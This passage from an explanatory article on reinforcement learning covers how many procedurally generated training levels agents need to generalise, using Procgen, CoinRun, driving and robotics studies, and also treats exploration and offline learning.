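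### Levels in a fixed order

In many older video games, levels come in a fixed order and the player must finish each one to reach the next. Cobbe and colleagues tested what agents learn under this arrangement by training them on a fixed sequence of levels in each Procgen game. The agents started every episode on the first level, moved on when they completed a level, and went back to the start when they failed. The researchers then tested them on randomly chosen sequences of levels.

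In most games, the agents became competent at the first several training levels, and their scores rose. Tests on random sequences of levels showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels. OpenAI called the apparent improvement "an illusion of meaningful progress".

The sequence could go on indefinitely, but agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game, so further training took place mostly on the same early levels. Because the fixed order also kept the number of levels small, the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. It does show that an unlimited supply of levels helps little if the agent never reaches most of them.

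### Procgen scores since 2024

Most studies use the easy mode because it is cheaper. To summarise all sixteen games, many now report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores and so limits the influence of a few very good or bad ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, used it to compare PPO with their own algorithm. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a network that represents game states in curved space. Both score well below the best agent of Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*. All the scores below are normalised returns on new levels after 25 million timesteps on 200 training levels:

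| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, from Chen and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| New algorithm of Chen and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Curved-space network of Klein and colleagues | not given | not given | 0.40 |
| VSOP, the starting point for Jesson and Jiang | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| VSOP-3D+, their best agent | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

VSOP is a training algorithm that encourages the agent to explore. VSOP-3D+ combines it with a larger network that receives the last 16 images instead of only the current one, so part of its lead may come from having more information and computing power. Even with these advantages, its mean score is only 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the score of the "blind" policy and 1 is near-optimal play.

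An average across games can also make it hard to see that agents failed completely in some of them. Chen and colleagues made large gains in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, but Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult. In Heist, Keshari's briefly trained agents averaged 2.88 points on new levels, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 3.15 points for random play.

The 200-level training set is still used in 2026, but not always to test generalisation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), a study of training methods, reports scores after 25 million timesteps on the same 200 levels that the agents trained on, so its scores are not comparable with those above. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses the easy-mode constants from 2019 but scores agents on only 20 levels per game. Hard-mode settings also vary. Trumpp and colleagues trained on 1,000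 levels for 100 million timesteps, which is twice the recommended number of levels and half the recommended number of timesteps.

### Other generated environments

Procgen mainly varies the layout, timing and appearance of its games. Other environments also generate new goals, new rules or new bodies for the agent to control, and they separate training from testing in different ways:

| Environment | What it is | What varies | Training and test levels |
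|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle Tower | A 3D tower to climb floor by floor | Floor plans, rooms, lighting, visual style | 100 training towers and 5 test towers; a harder test also holds back a visual style |
| MiniGrid | Small grid rooms with keys, doors and objects | Layout, objects, sometimes the written instruction | Usually a new level every episode |
| NetHack | A long dungeon game displayed in text characters | Maps, monsters, items | A new dungeon every game |
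| MiniHack | A toolkit for building tasks from parts of NetHack | Whatever the researcher leaves to chance | Set by the researcher for each task |
| Craftax | A survival game with crafting and dungeons | Terrain, dungeons, resources | A new world every episode |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Grid rooms where objects can turn into others | Layout, goals, and the rules for combining objects | Large lists of tasks that researchers can divide |
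| Kinetix | Physics puzzles in two dimensions | Shapes, joints, motors, and the machine under control | Random levels for training, hand-designed ones for testing |

If every episode uses a newly generated level, the agent can't memorise a small set, and its training score reflects performance on levels it hasn't seen. But that score doesn't show how well the agent would generalise after training on only a few hundred levels. To measure that, a researcher would have to restrict the training seeds, as in Procgen.

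XLand-MiniGrid and Kinetix test a broader kind of generalisation. An agent in XLand-MiniGrid may know how to move around a room but still have to work out which objects to combine. In Kinetix, the hand-designed test levels are puzzles that make sense to a person but that a generator placing parts at random would rarely produce. A low score on either benchmark is therefore not clear evidence of memorisation.

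### Generated buildings, research tasks and games in 2026

The CoinRun design is still in use. *Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) trained PPO on increasingly large sets of generated *Super Mario Bros.* levels and tested it on 1,000 others. Other researchers have applied procedural generation outside video games or changed who writes the generator.

*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It provides 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 for each of six types from houses to medium-sized offices, split into training and test sets. For the commercial buildings, the generator varies size, windows, insulation and air leakage, within limits suited to the local climate. Because these settings are explicit, researchers can choose what changes between training and testing. The benchmark has separate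 tests for new goals, new building properties, a different set of controls, and new types of building.

Taboga and colleagues compared three ways of training agents to keep houses at a constant temperature, using 100 test houses. Agents trained separately on each test house did best, as expected. An agent trained on a different house in every episode did considerably worse. It improved when it also received facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction, but it still controlled the temperature poorly in a few houses.

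*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, which generates research problems for AI agents that develop machine-learning algorithms. It is built from standard pieces of code and data sets. In one task, an agent might write a new loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, and experiment with it on two data sets. DiscoGen then tests the loss function on other data sets, which it keeps hidden by creating their code only after the agent has finished.

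The number of possible tasks grows very quickly. In a research area with $m$ replaceable pieces of code, $d$ data sets and $b$ versions of the underlying software, it is usually

$$N = 6b\,(2^m - 1)(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1).$$

The 6 comes from multiplying three ways of scoring the result by two kinds of starting code. Each of the $m$ pieces of code is either fixed or open to change, and at least one must be open, which gives $2^m - 1$ choices. Each of the $d$ data sets is used for experiments, for the final test or not at all, which gives $3^d$ arrangements. The remaining terms subtract the arrangements with no data set for experiments or none for the test.

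The fourteen research areas contain about 99 billion tasks in total, but this number overstates their variety. One area, in which several agents learn together, accounts for 98% of the tasks, and the median area has about 60,000. Many tasks also differ only in how they divide the same data sets. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the research area first and then a task within it.

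To test whether more tasks help, they also had a language model revise an agent's written instructions 30 times. Using 30 different tasks instead of repeating one raised the agent's rating on hidden data sets from 965 to 1,067 in familiar research areas, and from 983 to 1,024 in unfamiliar ones. The ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The gain in unfamiliar areas is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

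*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write games. Given a short description, the model produces a JavaScript file that people can play in a browser and agents can train on. An automatic check runs the same actions in two copies of the game and confirms that the images match. The researchers made versions of all sixteen Procgen games and eight Atari games this way. Training on the Procgen versions was on average 2.25 times as fast as on the originals.

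Users can also request changes that a seed could never produce. One variant of the brick-breaking game *Breakout* has three balls and smaller bricks, and a variant of *Q\*bert* has a much larger map. This makes it easier to test agents under new rules as well as on new levels. In the main experiments, however, agents trained on a new seed every episode, but the final test used only eight held-out seeds, although the generator could easily have produced hundreds more. By Hoeffding's inequality, a success rate measured on eight levels has a margin of error of about ±48 percentage points.

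## How many different levels does an agent need?

A level generator lets researchers change only the number of training levels while keeping the game, the algorithm and the training time the same. In such experiments, agents have needed anywhere from one level to more than 100,000. The number depends on the task and on whether the goal is to close the gap between training and test scores or to reach the best possible test score.

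### CoinRun with 100 to 16,000 levels

In the original CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million timesteps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes.

All nine agents had the same amount of training, so those with more levels trained less on each one. Over roughly 2 million episodes, the agent with 100 levels played each about 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels played each about 125 times.

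A score of 100 would mean collecting the coin every time. These are the results for the larger of two networks:

| Training levels | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 98.1 | 98.3 |

A "blind" policy collects the coin about half the time in Procgen's version of the game, so the test score of 66.6 after training on 100 levels is less impressive than it looks. Up to 4,000 levels, each doubling of the training set added roughly five points to the test score. After that the gains were small, with only two points added between 4,000 and 16,000 levels.

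The gap between training and test scores shrank from 12.9 points with 1,000 training levels to 1.8 with 4,000. Smaller sampling error alone would only have halved the gap, so the extra levels probably changed what the agents learned as well as making the training set more representative.

### Mazes that took 128,000 levels

The agent needed many more levels in RandomMazes. In this game it looks for a goal in a square maze 3 to 25 cells wide and sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it. Because the agent has to remember where it has been, Cobbe and colleagues added an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one timestep to the next. They again trained for 256 million timesteps, with three runs for each number of levels.

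With 1,000 mazes, the agents scored 92.1 in training and 68.1 on new mazes. With 16,000, the scores were 99.2 and 87.5, so the agents still failed on about one new maze in eight, although the same number of levels had almost closed the gap between training and test scores in CoinRun. The test score reached 97.7 with 64,000 mazes, and both scores were 99.1 with 128,000.

### When more levels raise the training score

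A third game, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins across the platforms of a larger level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The agent has to dodge moving monsters and sometimes retrace its steps, so it again needs a memory. The game is much harder than CoinRun, and the researchers trained each agent for 2 billion timesteps:

| Training levels | Training score | Test score |
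|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| New level every episode | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Agents trained on 25,600 levels did equally well on familiar and new levels, but agents with an unlimited supply of levels scored 30% higher on the test. More training levels can therefore still help after the gap between familiar and new levels has closed.

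As the number of training levels grew, the training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 and then rose to 16.0. In supervised learning, it usually only falls, because there are more examples to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A random collection of levels includes some easy ones, and skills from those can help the agent with harder ones, even though nobody sorts the levels by difficulty. With more levels, the agent is more likely to learn skills that work across many of them, and these skills also raise its training score.

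Easy levels matter more in reinforcement learning than easy examples do in supervised learning. A model can start learning from a hard labelled example immediately because the example includes the right answer, but a reinforcement-learning agent first has to find a reward. PPO failed to find one when it trained on a single hard Procgen level. In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues conclude that finding rewards can become less of a bottleneck when levels are more diverse.

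This explanation fits the fall as well as the rise. An agent can memorise 100 levels one by one, but 1,600 may be too many to memorise and too few to teach it general skills. The researchers did not test the explanation directly, for instance by removing the easy levels. They also stopped training before the scores had levelled off. With unlimited levels, the average eventually reached about 20 after 6 billion timesteps, so part of the rise could reflect faster learning rather than a higher final score.

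Other work also suggests that the order of levels matters. In one maze task in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), an agent trained on progressively harder levels from a set of 6,000 outscored one trained on levels drawn at random from about 4 billion.

### Up to 10,000 levels in Procgen

Three games, two of them closely related, are a narrow basis for a general rule, so Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on all sixteen Procgen games in hard mode. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps and ran each condition four times.

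Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, the training score also rose once the training set had passed a certain size, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms.

The figure of 10,000 levels is the upper end of a range, and it applies to one algorithm, one network and one amount of training. The gap between training and test scores can also close because the agent has learned very little, so Keshari recommends comparing both scores with random play on the same levels.

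### Control tasks that need only a few seeds

An agent can need far fewer levels if the levels differ only slightly. In June 2018, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds in several simple control tasks and tested them on 100 other seeds.

In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced, and the seed changes only the starting state. Agents that received four numbers describing the cart and pole did not overfit even with one training seed. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, about 10 seeds were enough to avoid overfitting.

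In Thrower, a simulated robot arm throws a ball at a box, and the seed determines where the box is. The average return on new seeds was about −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two and −53 after five. With 100 seeds it was −50, only slightly better than with five.

The researchers then made the task more varied by placing five boxes at random and telling the agent which one counted. This small change made agents overfit even with 100 training seeds.

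They also built a task from photographs and handwritten digits, to test agents on images that didn't come from a simulator. The agent starts in the middle of a hidden image, and each move uncovers a small square of it. After every move the agent guesses what the image shows, and the episode ends when the guess is right or after 100 timesteps. Agents trained on 10,000 different images of digits still did better on those images than on new ones.

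### Can the agents memorise random rewards?

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau tested how much these agents could memorise by corrupting the rewards during training. They divided the possible states into three bins, which in Cartpole, for example, were ranges of the pole's angle. With probability $p$, they multiplied the reward in a bin by a random number between −1 and 1. The multiplier differed between seeds but stayed the same each time the agent returned to a given seed. They then tested the agents with the original rewards.

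With one training seed, the agents learned the corrupted rewards. With 100 seeds, there were too many different corruptions to memorise, so the agents learned the underlying reward that the seeds shared. In Cartpole, training on 100 seeds worked until $p$ reached 1, when every bin had a random multiplier and performance collapsed.

Cartpole is an easy test because any agent that earns positive rewards for keeping the pole up will also do well with the original rewards. But the contrast between 1 and 100 seeds was similar in Thrower.

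The limit on memorisation also depends on the network. In the digit task, a larger network memorised random labels for all 10,000 training images. In the maze study from earlier that year, agents memorised 1,000 levels with random rewards. So the hundred seeds that prevented memorisation in the control tasks can't serve as a general threshold.

### What determines the number

The table shows roughly how many levels it took to close the gap in each task:

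| Task | What differs between levels | Levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, described by four numbers | Starting state | 1 |
| Thrower | Position of the box | 5 |
| Acrobot | Starting state | About 10 |
| Thrower with five boxes | Positions of the boxes, and which one counts | More than 100 |
| Handwritten digits | The image | More than 10,000 |
| CoinRun, larger network | Layout, obstacles, graphics | 4,000 to 16,000 |
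| CoinRun-Platforms | Layout, coins, monsters | 6,400 to 25,600 |
| RandomMazes | Size and layout of the maze | 64,000 to 128,000 |

The number of levels an agent needs depends most obviously on how varied they are. The two versions of Thrower use the same arm and physics, but adding more boxes raised the number needed from 5 to over 100. Variety matters to the extent that it changes the agent's best behaviour. Changing the starting angle of a pole barely alters how to balance it, whereas a new maze requires a new route.

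The number of levels an agent needs also depends on what it observes. When Zhang, Ballas and Pineau gave Cartpole agents images instead of the four numbers, the agents clearly overfitted, although the game and the kind of seeds were the same. The agents now had to learn which features of the image were relevant, and with few seeds they could pick the wrong ones. But image resolution alone does not explain the overfitting in RandomMazes, because Cobbe and colleagues found similar overfitting there with smaller images.

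An agent seems to need more levels when it has to use memory. In CoinRun, the agent needs to know how fast it is moving, and the researchers normally painted its speed onto the image. When the agent had to work out its speed from several recent images or with a memory, it generalised less well.

Comparing the maze games gives some support for this. Procgen's maze game generates mazes with the same algorithm and range of sizes as RandomMazes but shows the agent the whole maze, and no Procgen game needed more than about 10,000 levels. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differ in their networks, graphics and training time.

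The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the learning system itself. After training on 4,000 CoinRun levels, the smaller network scored 78.4 on new levels and the larger one scored 95.9. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, agents began to overfit when Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also trained them to predict the next state and reward.

None of these results gives a formula for how many levels a new task will need. In their 2018 summary of the CoinRun work, Cobbe and colleagues listed the relationship between a game's complexity and the number of levels needed as a question for future research.

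### Has the pattern held in 2025 and 2026?

Recent experiments have varied the number of training situations in driving, robotics and another platform game. In almost all of them, test scores again improved as the number grew, but the number at which scores stopped improving differed widely.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers on sets of 100 to 100,000 traffic scenes recorded on real roads. Each scene lasts nine seconds, and a single policy drives all the cars the researchers control. With 10,000 or more training scenes, results on training and new scenes did not differ significantly. On average, 99.8% of the cars in a new scene reached their destination and 0.4% collided with something. About 9% of the new scenes still contained at least one failure.

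*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses scenes from the same collection and adds a harder test. This test consists of the 200 scenes, out of 10,000 new ones, in which the car's path crossed those of other road users most often. The other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. With 10 training scenes, the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 31% of attempts. The rate rose to 60% with 100 scenes and 87% with 1,000, but only to 89% with 10,000 and 91% with 50,000.

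The agents may still have had more to learn when their progress slowed at 87%. According to the paper, the training scenes are short and contain few interactions between road users, so agents only occasionally practise difficult interactions. Another 40,000 scenes from the same collection would do little to correct that.

Robots that start with some skill may need far fewer training scenes. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with a model that had learned to control a robot arm by imitating demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning to make it better at placing one object on another in computer-generated scenes. As the number of training scenes rose from 1 to 50, success on those scenes fell from 94.3% to 80.5%, while success on new scenes rose from 53.2% to 77.9%, leaving a gap of only 2.6 percentage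 points.

Each of the fifty scenes contains much more variety than a CoinRun level, because the researchers also varied the lighting, the camera angle and the positions of the objects within it. The earlier training probably helped the model learn from so few scenes too, because the model already succeeded in about 10% of attempts before any reinforcement learning. This may also be why the training score only fell, since the model could find rewards from the start and had less need of easy scenes.

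In some experiments, each training situation is a different robot body. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) reports that scores on unfamiliar robots rose as the training set grew from 25 robots to 100. On sloping ground, they rose faster with one network design than with another. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) extends the range to about 1,000 bodies and also finds that more bodies help. Its evidence is less direct because the final policy learned by imitating expert policies, each trained by reinforcement learning to control a single body.

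One possible exception is *Witness* (2026), a study of agents that solve interactive puzzles. The agents trained on fixed sets of puzzles, and their gains carried over to new layouts with the same rules. *Witness* concludes that the agents needed a variety of rules but not of layouts. However, the comparison covers only the first 30 training steps, and in one of the four games the agent completed fewer of its training levels after those steps than before (1.9 against 2.8 on average). With so little improvement on the training levels, the comparison could not reveal much overfitting.

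The Mario study from November 2026 shows that the reward can also affect how many levels are useful. Arimura and colleagues trained three types of agent on the same sets of levels. The "runner" earned rewards only for making progress and finishing, the "killer" also for defeating enemies, and the "collector" also for picking up coins and other items. These are the percentages of 1,000 new levels that each agent won at least once in ten attempts:

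| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

The researchers summarised the trend using odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of not winning. On average, training on ten times as many levels multiplied the odds by 3.7 for the runner, 2.8 for the killer and 4.3 for the collector. But between 10,000 and 50,000 levels, the runner barely improved, the collector kept improving and the killer got worse.

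The win rates would be lower if the agents had only one attempt per level. The researchers also selected test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, so these were not a random sample of the generator's output.

All the agents trained for the same number of timesteps, so those with 50,000 levels visited each one less often. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies is riskier and may take more practice to learn, which would explain the killer's decline. Choi and colleagues likewise suspect that their robot's progress stalled beyond 25 to 50 scenes partly because it practised less in each one. Neither group trained the agents with the most levels or scenes for longer, so it is unclear whether more practice would have raised their scores.

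## Does more practice on the same levels help?

In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the agent trained on 16,000 levels did far better on new levels than the agent trained on 100, although it had played each training level only about 125 times, compared with 20,000 for the other agent. Because the agents differed in both the number of levels and the practice per level, finding the effect of practice alone requires keeping the levels fixed and training for longer.

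### Longer training on the same 200 levels

Keshari trained PPO on 200 levels of several Procgen games for 8 million timesteps and, in three of the games, also for 25 million. The results for two of them differ sharply:

| Game | Timesteps | Score on training levels | Score on new levels | Random play on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 8 million | 18.1 | 18.4 | 1.7 |
| StarPilot | 25 million | 30.0 | 27.9 | 1.7 |
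| Heist | 8 million | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Heist | 25 million | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

In StarPilot, agents trained for longer scored about 50% higher on new levels, even though a gap of 2.1 points opened between training and test scores. A growing gap therefore doesn't show that training has gone on too long. In Heist, where an episode earns either 10 points or nothing, longer training raised the share of training levels that agents finished from 44% to 69%, but they still finished about 30% of new levels, no better than random play.

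A plausible reason for the difference is that shooting enemies and dodging their fire works much the same way on every StarPilot level, and the agents were still learning to do this after 8 million timesteps. In Heist, an agent can improve by learning its way around the 200 mazes it trains on.

The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16 and updated the network 381 times instead of 1,953, so training time was not the only difference. But Heist agents trained with the standard Procgen settings also ended up scoring near or below random play on new levels.

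Longer training can even lower test scores. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 452 recordings of people shopping in WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. Given a written request, such as one for white waterproof Bluetooth speakers under $50, an agent has to find and buy a suitable item. With longer training, all three learning methods did much better on the training requests, but their scores on new requests began to fall.

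These agents were training repeatedly on the same recordings, so the extra training brought no new experience. With a validation set, the researcher can stop training when the validation score peaks.

Longer training helps more reliably when there are many levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, agents trained on unlimited levels were still improving after 2 billion timesteps. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) notes that training on more levels usually takes more interaction with the environment. A researcher who adds levels without adding timesteps may therefore underestimate how much the extra levels can help.

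### Exploration adds variety within a level

A skilled agent sees only part of each level because it keeps to the best route. Thousands of trips along that route may be of little use if a test puts the agent somewhere else. An agent that explores gets more varied experience from the same levels.

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this on a 5-by-5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in the same corner and has to reach a neighbouring corner, four moves away. It earns 2 points for arriving and loses 0.04 for every other move. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The best training route covers only 5 of the 25 squares and doesn't include the test start.

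The researchers compared two agents that kept their estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each action in each square. Without a neural network, neither agent could guess the value of a move it had never tried. One explored by making occasional random moves. The other always chose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent expects after taking action $a$ in square $s$, $t$ is the number of timesteps so far, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action there. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions.

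Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. Both agents learned to play perfectly from the training start. From the new start, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the agent that explored with random moves did much worse and varied widely between runs. The researchers chose each agent's exploration setting by its test score, so the agent using random moves did worse even at its best setting.

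In this grid, an agent could have walked to the test start during training. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) call such states reachable and ask whether exploration also helps with unreachable ones. They trained DQN on 40 starting situations in a small four-room building. The situations differed in the agent's position and direction, the goal and the location of the doorways.

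Every agent trained for 500,000 timesteps and kept all its past experience to learn from. The agents differed only in how long they took to phase out random moves, from 50,000 timesteps to the full 500,000. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

Agents that explored for longer had nearly the same training scores but did better on 40 new starts in familiar buildings. They also did better on 40 starts they could never have reached in training, in buildings with unfamiliar doorways. Since all the agents trained on the same levels for the same number of timesteps, the gain must have come from what they did within those levels.

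### The cost of exploring

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a cross-shaped grid to illustrate why exploring the training levels more widely might help in new ones. In each of the four training levels, the agent starts at the end of a different arm, with a different background colour, and has to move to the centre. An agent that always goes straight to the centre sees each colour paired with a single correct move, so it can learn to respond to the colour instead of its position. If it also visits the other arms in each level, the colour no longer predicts the right move.

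Exploration can also make the agent's estimates of future reward less accurate. When the researchers added some random moves to DQN's stored experience in the four-room task, scores on new levels rose slightly, but so did the average error in these estimates. Their alternative, Explore-Go, begins every training episode with a period of pure exploration. The agent then plays normally from wherever it ends up, so it practises reaching the goal from many more starting points. Explore-Go did better on new levels than DQN with or without the added moves. It also helped other algorithms, including PPO, though mostly in tasks where the agent has to reach a particular place.

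Counting visits is impractical in Procgen because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained several estimators and used their disagreement to identify where the agent had more to learn. Each of the $M$ estimators describes the range of possible returns with $N$ numbers. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the $j$th number from estimator $i$, and $\bar{\theta}_j$ is its average over all the estimators, the disagreement is

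$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{ij} - \bar{\theta}_j\right)^2.$$

Returns can also be uncertain because the agent can't tell which level it is in. More practice won't remove that uncertainty, but the estimators can converge on similar estimates of its size, so it adds little to $\hat{\sigma}^2$. The agent then spends less time on states that are merely unpredictable.

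In Procgen's standard easy-mode test, with five runs per game, the method's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Two methods that directed exploration towards every kind of uncertainty did worse than plain DQN. Better exploration can also improve an agent's performance on its training levels, so better generalisation may account for only part of the gain.

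Even undirected randomness can help. On 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones, or gave PPO a larger bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. Each change raised test scores more than any standard method against overfitting that they tried. Both changes also slowed learning, so they doubled training to 512 million timesteps. But in the maze game with diamonds, sticky actions and random starts during training helped only a little.

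### More transitions or more levels in a fixed log

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of transitions, without playing during training. Each transition records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Researchers can therefore change the size of the log and the number of levels in it separately.

Mediratta and colleagues did this with all sixteen Procgen games, using trained PPO agents to produce the logs:

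| What changed | What stayed fixed | Average transitions per level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 100,000 levels | 1 million transitions | 5,000 down to 10 | Test scores rose clearly; training scores changed little |
| 1 million to 10 million transitions | 200 levels | 5,000 up to 50,000 | Both scores rose slightly; the gap stayed about the same |

Ten times as much play on the same levels helped less than the same amount of play spread over more levels. However, the experiment is an imperfect test of variety. The largest log averaged ten transitions per level, too few for a full episode in most of these games, so it probably had no data from many of the 100,000 levels. The researchers also trained a new PPO agent for each number of levels, and the agents trained on more levels may have provided better examples to learn from.

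How varied a log is also depends on how its players behaved. Park et al. (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that offline agents often fail because in testing they reach states that the log doesn't cover. Logs from weaker players can help if those players visited a wider range of states.

Studies disagree about which learning method makes the best use of such logs. Mediratta and colleagues found that behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, did best on new levels. But *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for teams of agents, an offline reinforcement-learning method did best in each of four environments. It suggests that mixed-quality data explains the difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because behavioural cloning also did best in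 Procgen when half of the log came from a weaker player.

Offline methods also have to handle actions that the log doesn't contain. Many assume that these actions are worth less, an approach called pessimism. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that uneven pessimism does more harm than strong pessimism. In their example, a robot arm has to reach the centre of a circle from anywhere on its edge, but trains at only four positions, 90 degrees apart.

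The researchers trained networks on artificial estimates whose pessimism they could control. The arm stayed close to optimal at new positions when the estimates had the same pattern at all four positions, even with pessimism ten times the maximum return. When the pattern differed between positions, stronger pessimism lowered test scores. In a real log, the pattern can differ if players tried different actions in different levels.

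### When deleting old data helps

An agent that gathers data in several rounds may do better without some of it. Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, studied agents that must adapt to unknown physical conditions, such as the strength of gravity. Their policy takes the conditions as an input, and an estimator guesses them from the agent's last few observations and actions.

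The researchers trained the estimator in six rounds on 300 fixed sets of conditions, collecting 20,000 new samples in each round. In the first round, the policy received the true conditions. In later rounds it received the estimator's predictions, and wrong predictions changed how it behaved. Data from early rounds is therefore less like the data the estimator will receive in use.

After each round, the researchers deleted a random fraction of all the stored data. If they delete 20% each time, only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the first round's data is left by the fifth round. They measured the worst-case loss from not knowing the true conditions,

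$$\max_c \frac{J^*(c) - J_\pi(c)}{|J^*(c)|},$$

where $J^*(c)$ is the policy's average return when it knows the conditions $c$, and $J_\pi(c)$ is its return when it relies on the estimator. Lower values are better. These are averages over six tasks:

| Estimator | Without deletion | With the best deletion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow network | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Wide network | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.43 |
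| GRU, another network with a memory | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The last column shows the best result from three rates, which favours deletion, but the wide network still did worse with deletion. Deleting only the oldest data was not consistently better than deleting at random, which suggests that data from early rounds still adds useful variety.

Budhraja and colleagues also prove that deleting one random example can reduce test error in a simpler supervised problem. Training minimises the model's total error on the examples plus a penalty on large weights. Removing an example reduces the total error but not the penalty, so the penalty has slightly more influence. This can help if the training data differs from the test data, for instance because its labels are noisier. However, the proof assumes all the training examples come from the same source, so it doesn't show that outdated data explains the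 gains in the experiments.

### Levels, timesteps or episodes?

If the scores on training and new levels are close together and both still rising, the number of timesteps is probably what is limiting them, as it was for StarPilot after 8 million. If both scores have levelled off well below the maximum, the network may be what is limiting them. With unlimited CoinRun levels and the same 256 million timesteps, the smaller network scored 90.0 on new levels and the larger one scored 98.3.

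A rising training score with a flat test score, as in Heist, suggests that the agent needs more varied data. New levels are the most direct way to get it. The four-room experiments suggest that better exploration is also worth trying, especially when new levels are hard to make or unavailable. An agent that learns from a fixed log can't explore, so the log must already contain varied data.

More episodes on the same levels seem to help mainly when they start from different places. Restarting a level from the same square repeats a familiar problem, whereas Explore-Go has the agent practise from somewhere else in each new episode.

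## Why do agents trained on few levels fail on new ones?

Longer training on 200 Heist levels raised agents' scores on those levels but left their scores on new ones no better than random play. One explanation is that memorising a small set of levels earns more reward than learning the game. Another is that a few levels give an agent too little information to determine how the game works, and standard training doesn't prepare it to act under that uncertainty. Researchers have tried to calculate how many levels would guarantee good scores on new ones, but the results are usually far higher than what agents need in practice.

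### A level as a tree of fixed outcomes

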